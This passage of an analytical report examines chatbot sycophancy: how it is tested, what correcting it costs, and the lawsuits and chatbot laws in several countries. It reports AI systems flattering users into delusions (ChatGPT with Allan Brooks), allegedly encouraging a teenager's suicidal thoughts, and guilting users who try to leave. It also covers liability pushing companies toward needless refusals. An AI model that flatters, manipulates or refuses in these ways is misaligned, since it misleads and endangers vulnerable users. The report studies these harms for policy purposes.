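Referring users to other people can address isolation as well as emergencies. OpenAI says it has expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and trained ChatGPT to guide people towards friends, family or professionals. Social media platforms and search engines also show hotline numbers, but a chatbot can make more specific suggestions. If a woman has spent an hour complaining about her sister, it could help her plan how to start a phone call to her. The experiment in which people were more likely to have a difficult conversation after rehearsing it with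 AI suggests that this can work.

The published tests mostly check whether the chatbot makes a referral, not whether the user follows it. Some people have nobody suitable to call, and others may take repeated advice to see a therapist as a sign that the chatbot wants to get rid of them. Referral can also fail when the user does talk to someone, as it did for Brooks, whose best friend came to believe in the theory too.

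### Why fixes for feeds mostly don't carry over

Most well-known reforms of social media depend on posts that already exist and that many people can see.

| Fix for a feed | Why it doesn't fit a private chat | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | There are no posts to put in order, and the model has to write something | A fresh chat that ignores the user's profile |
| Hidden like counts | There is no audience and no public score | Giving users' thumbs-up ratings little weight in training |
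| Removing or correcting a post | Each reply is new, and its only reader has usually seen it already | Testing the model before release and checking risky replies before the user sees them |
| Outside access to data | Conversations are private and often intimate | Donated chat logs, or searches that return only totals |

Hiding like counts on Instagram removes a public number that encourages users to compare themselves with others. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is already invisible to other users, but the next model can still learn to flatter from it, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o.

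Chatbots have no feed to put in chronological order, but losing that remedy may not matter much. In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, three months of a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. It matters more that chatbots have no shared post to remove. Facebook can stop thousands of people from seeing a false story about a vaccine with one decision. A chatbot may repeat the story to a thousand users in different words each time, so the company has to correct the tendency that produces it.

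Tests of that tendency need to cover long conversations. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) describes a method of asking a model a question, challenging its answer over several rounds, and recording after each round whether the answer has changed and is still correct. This can detect a model that keeps its answer through three objections but changes it after the fourth. However, the test is far shorter than Brooks's 300 hours, and it works only for questions with a correct answer. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated audit has limited coverage of very long interactions, even though character drift is one of its measures.

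Giving a model an existing transcript to continue, known as prefilling, is a quicker way to test how it behaves late in a long conversation. Reporters did something similar when they had Claude and Gemini continue Brooks's conversation, and both encouraged him. A company could take transcripts from people who agreed to share them, cut each one after 50, 500 and 5,000 messages, and have each new model continue from each point. If the model did well at 50 messages and badly at 5,000, the company would know that its ordinary tests were missing problems that appear in long conversations. It still wouldn't know how a real person would have reacted to better replies, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues call for more long trials with people.

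Researchers outside the companies would also need to see how people use chatbots in ordinary life. They can read public social media posts and study a feed without the platform's permission, as Piccardi and colleagues did with a browser extension. But the best outside evidence on delusional spirals comes from 19 people who handed over their chatbot logs. Anthropic can use software designed to protect privacy to search hundreds of thousands of conversations, but the company decides what to look for.

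Companies could let approved researchers submit questions about the logs, such as whether sycophancy rises after the hundredth message, and give them only totals. An independent reviewer could check that the company had run the search properly. Publishing the logs themselves would be reckless, because many people in the Elon survey had told AI things they would not tell other people. Removing names would not be enough to protect them, since neighbours could still recognise the writer of a chat about a divorce, a rare illness and a job at the only school in a village.

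Even complete logs would leave gaps. Anthropic says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked, so it suggests interviewing people afterwards. Combining logs with interviews would be slow and expensive, but it would let researchers answer questions they couldn't answer with either alone.

### What correction costs, and who decides

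Designers could easily reduce sycophancy by making a chatbot disagree with everyone, and a test that counts only excessive agreement would give that chatbot a perfect score. Measures such as Anthropic's "wet blanket" score are therefore also necessary. The results of the number game suggest that contradicting users isn't the same as being accurate.

Making a chatbot sceptical also affects users who are telling the truth. One of the instructions in *TRUTH DECAY* tells the model to "be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user". That makes sense if the user insists that 7 times 8 is 54, but it could seriously harm someone like the woman whose husband blames her for every argument.

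More balanced replies would comfort some users less. A widower who talks to a chatbot most evenings may have no other company, and such replies may seem colder to him. The three-week trial found no special benefit for people with weaker social ties, but its conversations were about doubtful decisions, so its results are a poor guide to what he would miss.

Rehani and colleagues found that what people perceive as sycophancy has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to like chatbots that seemed excited to talk and dislike those that seemed obsequious, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. This suggests that a company could keep the excitement and cut the obsequiousness without upsetting many users. Uncritical agreement, the part most likely to mislead users, would be harder to remove. The participants were also rating other people's conversations,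 and may feel differently about their own.

The most basic objection is that correction is paternalistic. Adults can choose a partisan newspaper or a friend who always takes their side, and it isn't obvious why an AI company should stop them from choosing a flattering chatbot. The company would also have to decide when its users are wrong. In Anthropic's analysis, an automatic grader found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality, the highest rate for any subject. The grading was based partly on whether the chatbot was willing to push back. If a woman says that her dead mother is watching over her, it is hard to see what pushing back would achieve, or why Anthropic should decide that she needs it.

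This objection is strongest on faith, politics and taste, where reasonable people disagree and a few companies could nudge hundreds of millions of users in the same direction. It is much weaker when a chatbot tells someone that a failed program has broken the world's encryption, because preventing that false report would not limit anyone's freedom.

Quarrels fall somewhere in between, but a chatbot can often respond to them without flattering the user or siding against them. It can tell the man that it has only his account of the loan and ask what his brother would say. He can still ignore the question and decide for himself what to do. He may not be able to make an informed choice to use a flattering chatbot, because people often rate sycophantic replies as neutral. Even if he knowingly accepts the risk of bad advice, his brother has not agreed to the risk of being called a thief.

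## Courts and laws: which rules for social media carry over

If a man in the United States called his brother a thief on Facebook, the brother could sue him for defamation. A suit against Facebook would almost certainly fail, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot made up the accusation, there would be no user to blame, and the company behind the chatbot would be the obvious defendant.

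### Who wrote the words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it after a New York court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

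Under Section 230, anyone who is even partly responsible for creating a piece of information counts as a provider of it. When ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he had broken the world's encryption, it generated that sentence rather than quoting someone else. OpenAI could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and was answering Brooks's prompts, but the same is true of a newspaper columnist who answers readers' letters. The argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI, though their opinion doesn't bind a court.

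Federal appeals courts disagree about whether social media companies can be sued over what their feeds recommend. In 2024, a court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge from a video the app's feed had shown her. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. In 2025, a court in Virginia reached the opposite result in a case about Facebook's ranking of racist material.

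### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs usually try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company designed its product. A manufacturer can be liable if a product's design is unreasonably dangerous, and courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible at an acceptable cost. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a car crash after one of the passengers used the filter at over 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court in California let the case proceed because the complaint was about the filter and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

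This approach is harder to apply to chatbots. Lawyers can separate a feed's autoplay from the video it plays, but a chatbot's flattery is part of what it says. A claim about sycophancy therefore targets speech, and the company can invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech. In 1991 the same California appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. It held that product liability covers a book as an object but not the ideas in it.

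The more firmly a company claims a chatbot's reply as its own speech under the First Amendment, the harder it is to argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided it. The company can partly avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information.

A plaintiff would probably do best to sue over the decisions that made the model flattering. OpenAI, for example, chose the reward signals and safety tests for the flattering GPT-4o update before any user typed a prompt. A plaintiff could also argue that a safer design was feasible, since some recent models are far less sycophantic than others on the same test. The company might reply that the less sycophantic models cost more to run.

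Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing how the user of an AI companion fared with how he would have fared without it, and with how he would have fared if its makers had designed it more responsibly. Suppose a man would have become delusional anyway, but a more sceptical chatbot would have persuaded him to see a doctor in the first week. The chatbot he used did him no harm on the first comparison but a lot on the second, which is closer to the one that matters in a lawsuit over a chatbot's design.

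### Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI

The first prominent test came in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on the service. She alleged, among other things, that the app's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn families.

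Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the defendants had not explained why words produced by a language model should count as speech. She also accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. Character.AI had not relied on Section 230 when it asked her to dismiss the case.

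The ruling is a weak precedent. A single trial judge made it when she had to assume the allegations were true, and her distinction between product features and expression leaves the status of sycophancy unclear, because flattery is both. No appeals court will review the ruling, since Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Matthew and Maria Raine's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, continues in San Francisco. They sued in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. Their claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence, and they argue that OpenAI built the product to foster dependence. They also want a court to order OpenAI to check users' ages, provide parental controls and automatically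 end conversations about methods of self-harm.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025 it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that Section 230 blocked the claims. The referrals could help OpenAI, because they suggest that a safeguard was working, but they could also help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that the software had detected the danger and carried on with the conversation.

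A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, and her case also concerns what the company knew. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has responded that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If courts decide that companies that scan conversations for danger must act on what they find, some might prefer to scan less.

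### The trials of Meta and YouTube

Lawsuits against social media companies are further along. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she became addicted to social media as a child. A New Mexico jury had returned a verdict against Meta the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

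The Los Angeles jury awarded KGM $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, while the companies' lawyers repeatedly asked whether the evidence was about content that Section 230 protects. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies gave notice of appeal in July.

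The verdict is consistent with the research that finds tiny average effects on teenagers. The jury had to decide only whether, more likely than not, the companies' negligence had contributed substantially to one woman's problems. An average effect can be close to zero even if a few teenagers are seriously harmed. Because the verdict concerned one person, it provides very little evidence about how Instagram affects most people.

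The larger result came from the states. Twenty-nine of them had sued Meta in 2023, and four went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opening arguments set to begin in Meta's federal trial over child safety* (2026). Within ten days, Meta had settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12 billion and up to $17.1 billion. A separate Texas agreement could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

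Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. It will limit their daily use and night-time access, mute notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default and offer a chronological feed. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set degree of accuracy.

A chatbot company could easily adopt the limits on time and notifications. These limits would somewhat reduce compulsive use, but they wouldn't help a girl who asks one question about her best friend in the afternoon and gets a flattering answer.

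California passed a law requiring platforms to hide like counts from children by default. In September 2025 a federal appeals court blocked that requirement on free speech grounds, while leaving most of the law's limits on addictive feeds in place. Meta has now agreed to much the same restriction in a settlement. Regulators can sometimes use settlements to get changes they could not impose by statute, and this may also prove true of limits on flattery by chatbots.

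The most useful term for chatbots is the independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's raw data, internal documents and staff. Outsiders can see even less of private chats than of feeds, so such an auditor would matter more at OpenAI than at Meta. But the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

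The roughly $5 billion that isn't guaranteed depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and comparable payments. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who are restricted on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in seeing its rivals restricted, but it is probably right. A 15-year-old whose Instagram closes for the night can also move to an app other than those three, such as a chatbot.

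The settlement did not resolve claims by individuals and school districts. Another trial was due to start in Los Angeles in November, in a suit by two people who objected to endless scrolling and to Snapstreaks, which count how many days in a row two friends have sent each other something on Snapchat (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, 2026). Meta settled after jury selection began, and Snap followed two days before opening statements (Kitson, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026). Settlements like these compensate the plaintiffs but leave the legal questions open, and KGM's case may be the first in which an appeals court rules on them.

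### The states turn to OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, especially parents, by saying its products were safe when they were not. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. Private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen cases in California, and the courts there are handling many of them together.

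The states cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They made similar claims against social media companies. The public evidence of such intent is mixed, because OpenAI seems to have released its most flattering update by accident and withdrew it within days. Litigation could produce better evidence, since plaintiffs can demand internal emails and test results that researchers never see.

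A deception claim also avoids some of the difficulties of a design claim, because Section 230 doesn't cover what a company says about itself and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. But a successful claim may not stop a chatbot from flattering people, since a company that lied about its product's safety can comply with the ruling by describing the product more accurately, without changing it.

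### Laws written for chatbots

Several governments have stopped waiting for the courts. The laws and proposals below deal specifically with chatbots that people use for company.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Does it address flattery or dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts; a notice that the companion isn't human, repeated every three hours | Only through the notices |
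| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure where a user could be misled; a published self-harm protocol; for known minors, break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Only through the reminders |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Passed in 2026, in force from January 2027 | Disclosure and a self-harm protocol; a ban on manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Yes, for minors |
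| GUARD Act (US Senate bill) | Introduced October 2025 | Age verification for all chatbot users; no AI companions for minors; a notice every 30 minutes | For minors, by exclusion |
| China's rules on human-like interactive AI | Draft December 2025, final version in force since July 2026 | In the draft: intervention when users show dependence or extreme emotion; a reminder after two hours | Yes, for everyone |

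The American laws in force deal mostly with disclosure and emergencies. A self-harm protocol suits the severe cases, where a user says something that software can recognise and a sensible response exists. The disclosure notices are harder to defend. New York's law requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in three weeks, so he might have received as many as 100 reminders if he had lived in New York and the law had applied, but he already knew that ChatGPT was not human. Participants in the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so hardly any of them would have seen a reminder.

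California came close to going further. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. A separate bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain behaviours, including putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety, which is a fair definition of sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying that restrictions so broad might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no current model could be guaranteed never to flatter a user.

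Washington's law has a narrower target. For minors, its list of manipulative techniques includes excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use, and simulated loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. The second closely matches the farewell messages that De Freitas and his colleagues found on companion apps, and a regulator could check for it by ending conversations with a few hundred chatbots. Excessive praise is vaguer. If a girl shows a chatbot her first short story, it may be impossible to say which compliment was excessive, or whether anyone designed it to keep her talking. Oregon also passed a companion chatbot law in 2026, which lets injured users sue.

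Which chatbots a law covers matters as much as what it requires. New York's law covers systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a conversation about personal matters. A companion app clearly does all three, but a company could argue that a general-purpose chatbot does not. California's definition is broader. It covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs over several interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Most people who use AI for company use ChatGPT, so a law that covered only specialised apps would not protect most of them.

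The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, would also make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Beyond the notices, it would do little about sycophancy toward adults. Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. The classification would settle one of the questions Judge Conway had to decide, and the bill would apply to adults as well.

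In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The second question is the right one to ask about sycophancy, because the commercial motive for it is still mostly guesswork. The inquiry itself imposes no rules.

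China's approach is the most ambitious of these. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence. They would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, have a person take over when someone talked of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship. The draft addresses the mechanism of harm directly, and it covers adults as well as children. But it would also require companies to monitor the feelings of everyone who talks to their chatbots, and the Chinese state can demand that data. A user with doubts about the government might reasonably prefer a chatbot that flattered him but monitored him less.

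### Laws written for platforms

European, British and Australian laws on social media were mostly written for services where users' posts reach an audience. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, puts most of its duties on platforms that spread users' information to the public. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to mental health, and pay for an independent audit. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications broke the law because of their addictive design.

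A private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to the public, so it falls outside the EU's platform rules. The rules for search engines might apply instead. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for very large search engines. But a designation based on search might cover a question about train times and leave out a two-hour conversation about a divorce. The duty to assess risks would suit chatbots well because it doesn't depend on having posts to remove.

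The EU's AI Act covers private chats. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the techniques distort people's behaviour enough to impair an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

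Ordinary sycophancy would rarely meet all of those conditions. If a companion app makes a man feel guilty for saying goodbye, the technique is manipulative, but the extra ten minutes he may stay are not significant harm. If a chatbot tells a woman she treated her sister fairly, she may lose touch with her sister, which is serious, but it would be hard to prove that anyone had used a manipulative technique. The ban better fits the rare case in which a company knowingly encourages a delusion or an exclusive attachment. Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

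Europe's new Product Liability Directive may matter more. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which would not include loneliness or a broken friendship. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A European who develops psychosis after months with a flattering chatbot would not have to argue that the app is a product, as Garcia did, but would still have to show that it was defective and caused the illness.

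Data protection law also applies to private chats. Italy's privacy regulator fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no working system for checking users' ages. The law gives regulators some power over what user data chatbots store, but it doesn't let them act against chatbots for agreeing with users too much.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users can see each other's content, search services and pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, says a chatbot can be covered if users share what it produces or if it searches several websites. A chatbot that only talked to one person, without searching, was not covered unless it produced pornography. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would help with illegal images and with the encouragement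 of suicide, which is a crime in Britain. They would not apply to agreement that is legal, such as telling a man that he was right to shout at his wife.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The rule covers services that have a significant purpose of letting users interact with one another, so a private chatbot is exempt. A 14-year-old who loses her Instagram account can therefore still talk to ChatGPT. That may be better or worse for her, depending on whether she had used Instagram to message friends or watch strangers. Separate industry codes have, since March 2026, required companion chatbots to keep sexual material and content that encourages self-harm away from children.

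### Which rule reaches which harm

| Possible harm | Closest existing rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided beliefs | EU ban on manipulation | Almost everything short of significant harm |
| Worse handling of quarrels | None that fits well | The friend or relative is harmed but never used the product |
| Loneliness | China's rules; time limits like those Meta accepted | Harm that comes from brief daily conversations |
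| Dependence | Washington's ban on manipulative techniques; China's rules | Adults in Washington; attachment that forms without any manipulation |
| Delusions and self-harm | Crisis protocols in California and New York; product liability | Users who show no recognisable sign of crisis |

Legislators have done most about the harms at the bottom of the table, reasonably enough, because a death is far worse than an apology never made and is easier to write a rule about. They are also more likely to hear about deaths. Megan Garcia and the Raines testified before Congress about their sons' deaths, but nobody testifies that his sister stopped calling him because she found a chatbot more understanding.

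The other imbalance is between children and adults. Politicians from both American parties agree on protecting children, and courts give them more latitude to do so. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but he said the national law he wanted should not override state child-safety rules. Protections for adults are therefore more vulnerable to challenge, even though most of the trial evidence concerns adults.

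### The case against new rules

Opponents of regulation can find considerable support in the research, and legislators would probably not ban a food additive on similar evidence. In the longer trials, the average effects on wellbeing and relationships were mostly small or undetectable, and no one can tell from the severe cases how often chatbots cause such harm.

Free speech is a second difficulty, at least in the United States. A law against agreeing with users would restrict which opinions companies' software may express. An official applying it to a conversation about abortion or God would have to decide when agreement was excessive, and that official might work for a president the user voted against. Courts are more likely to uphold rules that require a plain factual notice, but the notices tested so far barely changed the influence of flattery, so these rules are among the least likely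 to work.

Age verification threatens privacy. About half of US adults use chatbots, so the GUARD Act as introduced would make more than 100 million adults prove their age, many of them perhaps by uploading identity documents. In October 2025 Discord said that hackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users from a company that helped with customer support, including appeals over age checks. A leak that linked people's names to what they told a chatbot about their marriages would be much worse. Companies can estimate ages from behaviour instead, but that means analysing the same intimate conversations.

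Strict rules could also remove help that people use. If a company can be liable for a bad answer about suicide but faces no penalty for refusing to answer, its lawyers will favour refusing. A 16-year-old who can't talk to his parents would get a helpline number, which he may not ring. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while facing lawsuits and political pressure. Some of those teenagers were probably better off, but others may have moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

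Schneier thinks that waiting is the greater danger. He calls leaving social media unregulated the biggest mistake we made with it, and fears that we will repeat it with AI. In April 2026 he complained that American social media was still largely unregulated. Meta agreed a few months later to redesign its apps for teenagers, but this was more than twenty years after Facebook's launch, and researchers still disagree about what social media does to the young. If governments wait for researchers to settle that question for chatbots, they may wait decades.

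Both sides are more persuasive about some rules than others. A crisis protocol costs little, restricts almost nobody and addresses the worst outcomes, so it needs little evidence to justify it. Banning companion chatbots for adults would require far more evidence than exists. The decision is closer for teenagers, because the severe cases are real but hardly any of the randomised trials included teenagers. Banning chatbots from feigning distress when users say goodbye seems easy to justify for any age group, since a product that doesn't deceive its users would lose nothing.

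Because the evidence is weak, lawmakers also have a reason to require more of it. A law could make large companies test for sycophancy over long conversations before release, publish the results and let an auditor check them, much as Meta must now open its records. This would not restrict the opinions a chatbot expresses, but it might still face a free speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A measured error rate is more factual than such a report, but the law would have to specify the test, and researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy.
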